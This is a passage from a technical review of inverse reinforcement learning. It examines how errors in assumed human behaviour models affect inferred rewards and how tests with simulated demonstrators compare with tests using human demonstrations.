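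This result is less worrying than it sounds. A diner with β = 1 who values soup 0.001 more than salad orders soup 50.025% of the time when only those two are on offer. A habit worth 0.002 points in favour of salad would reverse the inferred preference, and the true and inferred rewards would be at distance 1 because STARC ignores scale. Yet the diner loses only 0.001 points by getting the wrong dish. Skalse and Abate concede that very small rewards are not much of a concern by themselves, but say that requiring a minimum reward size doesn't avoid the result. Most of a large reward can be shaping or a constant, which has no effect on behaviour, but the people in these examples are still nearly indifferent between all their options.

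The errors in the discount factor and the dynamics are different. The borrower has a real preference of 0.8 points for the two-step route. At 0.91, the true and inferred rewards differ by almost ten.

### What a matched test leaves out

A matched test gives the method the demonstrator's own discount factor and dynamics, so the method has no error in either. These are the two errors for which the theory offers no guarantee, however small they are. A method could therefore get a perfect score and still fail if its discount factor or dynamics were slightly wrong.

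Making the simulated demonstrator noisier doesn't fill this gap, because the noise parameter β, though easy to vary, is the one setting that can be wrong in both noisy models without changing the inferred ranking. A test that mismatches only β therefore mostly confirms a theorem. It would be more informative to change the discount factor by a few hundredths, or to let the demonstrator plan with slightly wrong transition probabilities, especially with a known reward that contains large gains and losses that nearly cancel.

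### A bound on the average error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the value of a goal or the position of a target, and infer the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If a person chooses an option 50% of the time and the model predicts 57%, the divergence is about 0.01.

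For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, they first construct a demonstrator that diverges from the model by as little as one likes in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The recordings contain only the actions to which this demonstrator gives the highest probability density, so the error doesn't come from having recorded unlikely actions by chance.

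In one illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ sets the reward. A demonstrator gets more reward for low numbers when θ is near 0 and for high numbers when θ is near 1. The single recorded action is 1, so a Boltzmann method infers a θ close to 1. But the true θ is close to 0, and the demonstrator has a bias that multiplies the weight of a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator still hardly ever acts in it, so its overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts.

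Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to happen in practice, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that somebody recorded. Their main result excludes such cases. Averaged over possible recordings,

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, given the true reward and weighted by how often the person visits each state. Halving D halves the bound, so a better model of people brings a better guarantee.

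The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model must meet. For any single action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The curve then has at most one peak and falls away from it at a guaranteed minimum rate. If the model is nearly right, the true θ fits the recordings almost as well as the best-fitting θ does. The two values are then almost equally high near the peak of a sharply bending curve, so they can't be far apart, which gives the bound.

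Hong and colleagues explain in everyday terms that, under this condition, an action that has become less attractive as the reward for something rises can't become attractive again if that reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

They also give a simple case where it fails. On a 3×3 board, the value of going up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can't tell which of the two ranges θ is in, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

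### How tight is the bound?

Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between options A and B, and θ is the amount by which A is better, between −5 and 5. The true θ is 0.3, but a habit worth 0.3 points pulls the person towards B, so they choose each option half the time. A Boltzmann method with β = 1 infers that θ is 0, an error of 0.3.

The divergence here is 0.011. The curvature c is smallest when one option is far better than the other, because the choice is then almost certain and changing θ barely affects it. At the ends of the range, c is about 0.005, so 2/c is about 400 and the bound on the error is 2.1 points, seven times the actual error.

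Hong and colleagues also bound D itself for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max,

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ_model − γ_person| / ((1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_person))

With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. A divergence that large allows almost any difference in behaviour. The formula shows that D must eventually shrink as the discount factors converge, but it gives no useful figure for a discount factor that is off by 0.01. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on the experiments.

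### Experiments with simulated biases and human pilots

The gridworld experiments used three 8×4 boards with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. An agent that entered lava or the waypoint was stuck there, and 30% of moves went in a direction the agent had not chosen. The method had to infer only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It received the exact frequency of the demonstrator's visits to each state, so there was no sampling error.

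Hong and colleagues gave the demonstrators one of two biases. Some underestimated the chance of a stray move and headed for the goal past the lava when the waypoint was safer. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence, without sudden jumps.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates between 0 and 1. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how much acceleration a unit of engine power gives, and another had its training stopped early. Each result came from ten samples of 10,000 observations.

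Ten people played a simplified version with a separate button for each action. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the human demonstrator. They then varied the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation itself by changing how likely the model was to act like the imitation. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the model became more like the imitation, and small errors in the model never produced a very bad estimate.

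This is evidence that one real bias, which nobody designed, behaves as the bound predicts. But at the human end of the scale the assumed model and the demonstrator are the same program, so that last step is a matched test and is sure to go well. The smooth path towards it is more informative, but every model along that path is a blend of two known pilots. A researcher who tries to improve a model of people may instead get some parts right and others wrong.

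The reward was also unusually simple. Hong and colleagues knew the right answer because they had placed the pad, and the method only had to find one number, the pad's position. If some players had cared more about a gentle descent or a quick game than about the pad, the experiment could not have detected it.

### Why the results are compatible

Skalse and Abate reach pessimistic results because they require a method to be safe for every possible reward, so a single bad pair is enough for failure. Hong and colleagues reach more optimistic ones because they consider the average error over recordings from one person with one true reward.

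The studies also differ in what they assume the method already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would single out one θ, because they treat identifiability as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including shaped ones that no amount of behaviour can distinguish. In the experiments, only one number was unknown, so there was no room for shaping.

Suppose that, on the two-step route, the method is given a reward of 1 for finishing at once and 0 for the first step, and has to infer only the reward on the second step. The true value is 2 and the person's discount factor is 0.90. A method that assumes 0.91 returns 1.98, an error of 1%. The assumed discount factor is wrong by the same amount as before, but the restriction rules out the rewards that caused the problem. If the person is a borrower, the restriction is false, but the method still returns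 1.98.

How the distance between two rewards is measured also matters. Suppose the method is given the value of the borrower's first step, 900, and infers only the second. It returns about −987 instead of −998, again an error of about 1%. Yet at a discount factor of 0.91, the route comes out 0.8 ahead of finishing at once under the inferred reward and 9.18 behind under the true one. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues on this point, since two rewards can have similar values and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold.

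Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. The two lines of work suggest that a better behaviour model will usually give a better reward when the researcher already knows most of the reward's form, but that this is not assured when the form is open. The form is more open when the task is to learn what a stranger values than when it is to find a landing pad.

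### When the behaviour model is unknown as well

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a person's behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and the behaviour model. A method therefore can't avoid the risk of assuming a model by inferring both from behaviour.

They call the behaviour model a planner, p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, for every situation, and looks for a planner and a reward with

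p(R) = π

Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π will do. For a diner who always orders soup, at least four explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Soup is best | Picks the best dish |
| Soup is worst | Picks the worst dish |
| All dishes are worth 0 | Orders soup whatever the reward |
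| 1 for doing whatever the diner in fact does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

All of these make the same predictions about every future meal. Changing the menu wouldn't distinguish them, because the policy already covers every menu. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one due to shaping, which observers can reduce by watching an agent with the same reward under a second discount factor or in a second environment. That remedy works only if the planner is known.

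Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that the loss can be large. Whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst regret possible. One such reward is either the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies or the negative of that reward. The assistant's regrets on these two add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

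### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists face the same difficulty when many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

The first concerns degenerate explanations, such as a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. In the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the person, running the planner on the reward produces π, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for π. Another short addition turns that into a program for a planner that ignores its input and returns π, paired with a reward of zero. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to the reward for doing whatever the person does.

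Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite of what we think, and plans against those wants, is about as simple as the original explanation.

Second, the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these. It has to specify every bias and how strong it is. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person after hearing an argument. None of this information is in the policy, so including it makes the explanation longer.

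Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first part, given a suitable programming language, but they label the second a conjecture. The difference matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program length. If the reasonable explanation were 20 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, a small difference for a program, it would be about a million times as probable. The conclusion that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations therefore depends on the conjecture that the reasonable one is longer. This conjecture is plausible, since a detailed theory of someone's mistakes contains more than a record of what they do, but the support for it is qualitative.

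The reversed reward case doesn't depend on the conjecture in the same way. A program that looks for the lowest cost is about as long as one that looks for the highest reward, so the programming language determines which is a few bits shorter. More data can't help, because two explanations that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, makes this point about scientific theories in general and adds that such a difference is irrelevant for making predictions. The difference does matter for an assistant that has to act on someone's preferences, because with the reversed reward it would avoid giving soup to a person who wants it.

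### Testing the assumptions of the theorem

One could object to the choice of programming language, since somebody could design one in which the reasonable explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this requirement, and a language that favoured the right answer would already contain the knowledge that the method was supposed to infer.

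Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work either. If running time counts as well as length, the planner that ignores its input is still as simple as before. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude the last two explanations in the table, but not the reversed one. It would also allow mixtures that use one of the excluded explanations in some situations and the other in the rest.

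A more basic objection is that nobody believes people always choose what they like least, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. People routinely infer each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake. One example is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation. The theorem shows only that such assumptions must come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. The paper leaves open how few of them would be enough.

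Assumptions about how people choose may also be least reliable where they matter most. For example, a smoker who wants to stop but keeps buying cigarettes does worse than chance by their own standards. A method that assumes people choose better than chance will infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

Another option is to examine how the demonstrator reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may like Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confident play that he is ahead. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were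 high or low. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

A recovery test hides this difficulty because the researcher wrote both the simulator's planner and its reward. If a method that infers both passes the test, it must have chosen the right explanation because of assumptions its designers built in, since the simulated behaviour was just as compatible with the reversed reward and with a reward of zero. Passing the test shows that those assumptions suit the simulator. Whether they suit people depends on how closely the simulator's mistakes resemble human ones.

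## Do simulated human biases make the test more realistic?

One way to make simulated demonstrators more like humans is to program human mistakes into them. Researchers have built demonstrators that are short-sighted, over-optimistic, misinformed or still learning, and checked which inverse reinforcement learning methods can still recover their rewards.

The results fit into a table with a row for each simulated demonstrator and a column for each method. If the rows and columns are in the same order, the matched tests lie on the diagonal, and the new information comes from the mismatched tests in the other cells.

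### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave their demonstrators false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They also gave them hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum but changes their mind on the 30th day, a reversal that a constant discount factor never produces.

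A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, while a "sophisticated" one does. In one of the paper's examples, a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

Their method calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the agent's behaviour. They tested it on three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full version gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café and had twice given in to temptation.

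Evans and colleagues judged this answer by asking 50 people what they thought the agent preferred. 54% said the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of its walks. People without that evidence more often suggested false beliefs or a simple preference. The experiments show that people consider such explanations, but people can also be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

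### Twelve demonstrators and several methods

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a method could learn a demonstrator's bias from data instead of assuming it. They first trained a neural network to take a board and its rewards and return the policy the demonstrator would follow. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards on a new board until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour there.

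Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine both a planner and a reward, so the method needs extra knowledge. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on all similar boards. In one version, they also gave the method the true rewards for 7,000 boards and used it to infer the rewards for 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner.

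The tests used random 14×14 boards with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated demonstrators were six kinds of planner, each with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where its moves would lead, and underconfident about this. The scores below are the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use the neural network, while the last uses an exact planner designed for an optimal demonstrator.

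| Demonstrator | Assumes optimality | Assumes Boltzmann noise | Learns bias from known rewards | Learns bias, starting from optimality | Exact planner, assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 (matched) | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 (matched) |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
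| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 (matched) | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

When a method assumes the demonstrator is optimal, adding noise to the demonstrator cuts the score from 87.3% to 8.5%. The matched cells don't show this sensitivity because the assumption holds there. The two methods that learn the bias avoid this drop and have the best average scores.

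However, the biases themselves did little damage. The exact planner wrongly assumed that all five noiseless biased demonstrators were optimal, yet it still scored between 87.5% and 98.9%, more than either learning method did on any of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and an agent that knows where this square is can go there and stay. The wrong assumption might have lowered scores more in a task where the second-best square mattered.

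The ranking of the methods also depends on which demonstrators are included. On the six noiseless ones, the exact planner averages 95.8% and the method with known rewards 86.6%. On the six noisy ones, the averages are 48.1% and 92.5%. The overall average weights all 12 equally, but nobody knows what mixture would represent people.

Shah and colleagues also ran the second learning method without its optimal starting point. Its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, but when the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves with 72.4% accuracy, better than any other method. The exact planner, which had recovered by far the best reward, was only 25.7% accurate. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. A method can therefore predict behaviour well with a nearly worthless reward, because its planner makes up for the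 errors.

The 7,000 known rewards would be hard to obtain if the demonstrator were a person. Someone would have to decide what the person wanted in each task, and any mistake would become a bias in the learned planner.

### When a bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produced biases systematically by altering the Bellman update, the calculation that a planner repeats until its values settle:

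V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each part of the formula can be changed to produce a different bias:

| Part changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Noisy choices |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| The reward r | Loss aversion, or indifference to the size of large rewards |
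| The sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discounting or number of updates | Short-sightedness |

The experiment tested these demonstrators in 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. The method was given the exact bias and its strength, and its score was the probability it assigned to the true reward. With enough data, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting where the biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did.

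One of their examples, on an icy 5×5 board, shows why. A large reward is worth 4, and a smaller, closer one is worth either 1 or 0. An optimal agent heads for the large reward in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the small reward's value. A short-sighted agent goes to the small reward only if it is worth 1, so its behaviour does reveal that value.

The same thing happened in a driving simulator with four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, and the method did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. The method's average log loss was 1.383 with the seven-step drivers and 0.690 with the three-step drivers, roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the true reward from 25% to 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to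 act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations.

These gains come from matched tests, in which the method is given the demonstrator's bias. When the method assumed Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be worse than the prior it started with. On the icy board, a short-sighted agent may pick the small reward because the large one is beyond its planning horizon. A method that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

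The two studies measure different things, so this result is compatible with the high scores that Shah and colleagues found for biased demonstrators. In Shah's test, an agent can earn most of the reward by finding the best square, even if the inferred values of the other squares are wrong. Chan and colleagues' score heavily penalises a method for assigning high probability to the wrong reward, whether or not the error would change an agent's actions.

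Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the bias often helps. In many cases, a method that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true when the method assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor or a short planning horizon. This is encouraging for researchers who already know roughly how a demonstrator's planning is biased, but it doesn't help researchers find out what the bias is.

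### Demonstrators who are still learning

All these demonstrators make the same mistakes throughout, but people get better at a new task with practice. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) replaced the assumption of fixed, near-optimal behaviour with a known learning rule. The demonstrators start with all value estimates at zero, update them after each run, and choose actions by the Boltzmann rule.

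A learner can reveal preferences that an expert can't. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with even odds. An expert knows that the choice of button makes no difference, so its choices don't show which fruit it prefers. A beginner that likes apples and happens to get one from the left button will become more likely to press left again. An observer who saw the apple can infer the preference from this change. Giles and Chan also built four rewards that differed only by shaping, which an expert's behaviour can't distinguish. When the demonstrator was a learner, their method gave the true reward a probability close to 1. This works only if the observer knows how the learner updates its estimates and what those estimates were at the start.

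They then tested a two-by-two version of the table on an icy board with 25 candidate rewards. The demonstrator was either a learner or an expert with Boltzmann noise, and the method assumed one or the other. When the assumption was wrong in either direction, the probability of the true reward after 181 runs was barely above its initial 4%. When the method treated a learner as an expert, the early runs caused the most error, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. For one learner in the middle of the range of rules they tried, the method still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the wrong rules.

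Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can recover without knowing the exact learning rule. One of their assumptions is that the learner has "no regret", meaning its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn the best action in each state by assuming it is the one the learner took there last. But, as with an optimal demonstrator, the observer can't learn how good the other actions are.

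Abdel Sadek and colleagues alternatively assume that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule and its value estimates converge to the truth. Its choice frequencies then determine the values of all actions in the states it keeps visiting, up to a constant for each state. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. A person who never overcomes a bias would fit neither assumption.

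### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that someone can state an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, instead of modeling the demonstrators' mistakes. Their method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only narrow this set or leave it unchanged.

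The test used a 20×20 board with 20 portals that move an agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and walked past the others. Error was measured as how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the inferred reward. A maximum-entropy method improved little with more demonstrators, from an error of 0.564 with one to 0.550 with 20, because most of them ignored any given portal. The new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 over the same increase.

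A reward that is the same everywhere would have zero error, so low error alone doesn't prove that a method has recovered the true reward. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

The simulated demonstrators also had conveniently different gaps in knowledge, so at least one of them knew how to use each portal. If people all share a bias, adding more of them may not expose it. A stated limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. With people, that requires a performance measure that doesn't depend on the unknown reward.

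### Biases that nobody programmed

Mismatched tests are good at exposing fragile methods, but as with matched tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing. A method that works on nine out of ten simulated biases doesn't therefore have a 90% chance of working on a person, because the ten are biases that somebody had noticed and could write as code, not a random sample of human biases. Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

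Adding a bias to both the simulator and the method also produces a matched test. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who plan using only the objects they notice. The method was given the reward and the simulator's model of attention, and had to infer each driver's tendency to overlook parked cars, traffic cones or ice from 125 trajectories. Even so, it estimated the tendency to overlook cones better than the tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that a simulated driver usually notices it whatever its bias, so the bias rarely affects its driving. The test shows which biases would be hard to detect if people's attention worked as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether that assumption is true.

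Programmed biases also tend to be more regular than human ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning from human feedback, criticizes methods that adjust for bias by treating every response to a given scenario as equally unreliable. Some people don't show the bias in that scenario, and these methods discount their answers as much as everyone else's.

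### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models learn from human writing, so they might reproduce human quirks that nobody programmed. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on conjoint experiments, which are surveys where people choose between options that differ in several attributes, such as two immigrants with different professions and countries of origin. From many such choices, researchers estimate how much each attribute raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen.

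Hung and colleagues repeated six published studies, covering 13 experimental set-ups, with five language models. Each simulated respondent received a real participant's demographic details and the same choices.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often respondents chose each attribute | Close to the human figures in all set-ups, for all five models |
| Which whole bundles respondents chose | Mixed, with every model failing in three of the six studies |
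| Direction of each attribute's effect | Often correct |
| Size of the effects | Often wrong by more than 0.05, about the size of a typical effect |
| Effects within subgroups | Less reliable than the overall effects |
| Individual participants' choices | No model reached the required accuracy in any set-up with usable data |

The first result can hold while the others fail. Suppose half of a restaurant's guests choose soup with tea and half choose salad with coffee. A simulation in which half choose soup with coffee and half choose salad with tea would match how often guests choose each item, but it would never produce a meal that a real guest chose.

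Switching language models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would explain, and no model was consistently best. The models' training data may also have included the published findings, so Hung and colleagues treat the agreement on overall results as an upper bound. They used models that ordinary researchers could afford and left out those designed for extended reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

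Another drawback of using a language model in a recovery test is that it has no known reward. A researcher could supply one by telling the model what to value and asking it to act like a hurried commuter. The researcher could then compare the inferred reward with the supplied one, but the test would be realistic only if the model turned that reward into choices as a commuter would. IRL often has to learn from one person's sequence of choices, and the simulated respondents did worst on individual choices.

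## Do methods that succeed on trained agents also succeed on people?

The most direct way to test whether a simulated demonstrator is a good substitute for a person is to give the same methods demonstrations from both and compare the results. If every method does worse on human data but the best one stays the best, researchers can still use trained agents to choose between methods, but not to predict how well a method will do on human data. If the order of the methods changes, tests on trained agents can lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

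Few studies have tested the same method on both trained agents and people, and most of those measured how well the resulting agent does a task, not whether an inferred reward is right.

### The largest comparison

For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in adversarial imitation. Methods in this family, such as GAIL and AIRL, reward an agent for steps that a discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

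The experiments used ten tasks, counting the same environment with a different type of demonstrator as a separate task. In five, simulated bodies learned to walk or run from a trained agent's demonstrations. In three more, also with demonstrations from a trained agent, a five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The last two repeated the door and hammer tasks with demonstrations from a human operator. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the methods received only every 20th step of each.

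An agent's score was the environment reward it earned, averaged over training. Orsini and colleagues judged each option, such as a reward formula, by varying the other settings at random and taking the 95th percentile of the scores. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect from trying 13 random combinations and keeping the best.

The best options depended on who had given the demonstrations:

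| Design choice | Best with trained agents | Best with the human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that turns the discriminator's output D into a reward | log D − log(1 − D), from AIRL | −log(1 − D), from GAIL |
| What the discriminator sees | States and actions, on most tasks | States only |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation, at or near the top on every task | PUGAIL |

Regularisers stop the discriminator from memorising its examples. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, and PUGAIL allows for the possibility that some of the agent's steps are as good as the demonstrator's. Regularisation also mattered more with human data, where smaller discriminators and slower learning worked better. On the four easiest walking and running tasks, agents did very well without a regulariser, so a researcher who tested only on those tasks would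 have had little reason to add one.

Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that testing only on artificial demonstrations, which is common, may produce algorithms that do badly on human ones.

### Why the human demonstrations were different

Orsini and colleagues offer several explanations. People often stop to think before acting, so the recording shows the same state followed many times by doing nothing and once by the action that matters. People may also act differently in the same state, and their actions can depend on earlier events as well as the present state.

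All three standard behaviour models in IRL would produce wrong inferences from such a pause. If a recorder takes ten samples a second and a person waits three seconds before reaching for a door handle, the record contains 30 samples of waiting and one of reaching. A method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would infer that waiting is worth log 30, or about 3.4 points, more than reaching.

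People also stop when they think the job is done. The operator could end a demonstration at any time, while the imitating agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Some demonstrations were longer. The agent therefore couldn't match the operator's behaviour exactly, however well it learned.

This may explain why a different reward formula worked better. Suppose the operator leaves once the door is open, but the agent has to stand there for another 50 steps. The discriminator learns to give each of those steps a very low probability of coming from the operator, say 0.001. The AIRL formula then gives a reward of −6.9 per step, while the GAIL formula gives 0.001. In theory, with a perfect discriminator, the AIRL formula minimises a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the agent visits a state the demonstrator never visits. The corresponding measure for the GAIL formula can't exceed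 log 2, about 0.69. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when a perfect match is impossible. The GAIL formula also favours long runs, but that can't explain the better results here, because the agent couldn't control the length of its runs.

The difference in length may also explain why hiding the actions helped. An agent that makes the same movement at a different speed passes through similar positions but needs different actions.

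### What the study leaves open

Only two environments had human data, which Orsini and colleagues say makes general conclusions hard to draw. Their explanations are also hypotheses, since they didn't test, for example, the effect of removing the pauses from the recordings.

The environment's reward didn't exactly match the operator's goal either. It is highest when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier. In the hammer data, some demonstrations earned so little reward that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures. The researchers still consider the environment's reward a reasonable measure of an agent's quality, and it probably is for an agent that has to open doors, but it is a less reliable measure of what the operator wanted.

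The study also didn't measure reward recovery. This matters for AIRL because Fu and colleagues gave its discriminator a potential-shaping term and a term for the agent's own policy so that the learned reward would work in new environments. In the large study, the shaping term made little difference to the scores, and the policy term lowered them considerably, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. Someone choosing a design by these scores would therefore remove both terms, which were intended to recover the reward.

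### Human and machine data in robot manipulation

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares six algorithms that learn from fixed recordings. Two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a drink can into a bin, had data from both machines and people. The machine data came from a reinforcement learning agent recorded at regular points during its training. The people steered the simulated robot arm with smartphones. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill gave 50 each.

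The success rates on the can task, in percent, were:

| Algorithm | Trained agent | One experienced operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline reinforcement learning) | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 |
| Copying with memory of recent steps | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain copying | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| IRIS (subgoals and learned values) | 48.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Copying with subgoals | 40.7 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
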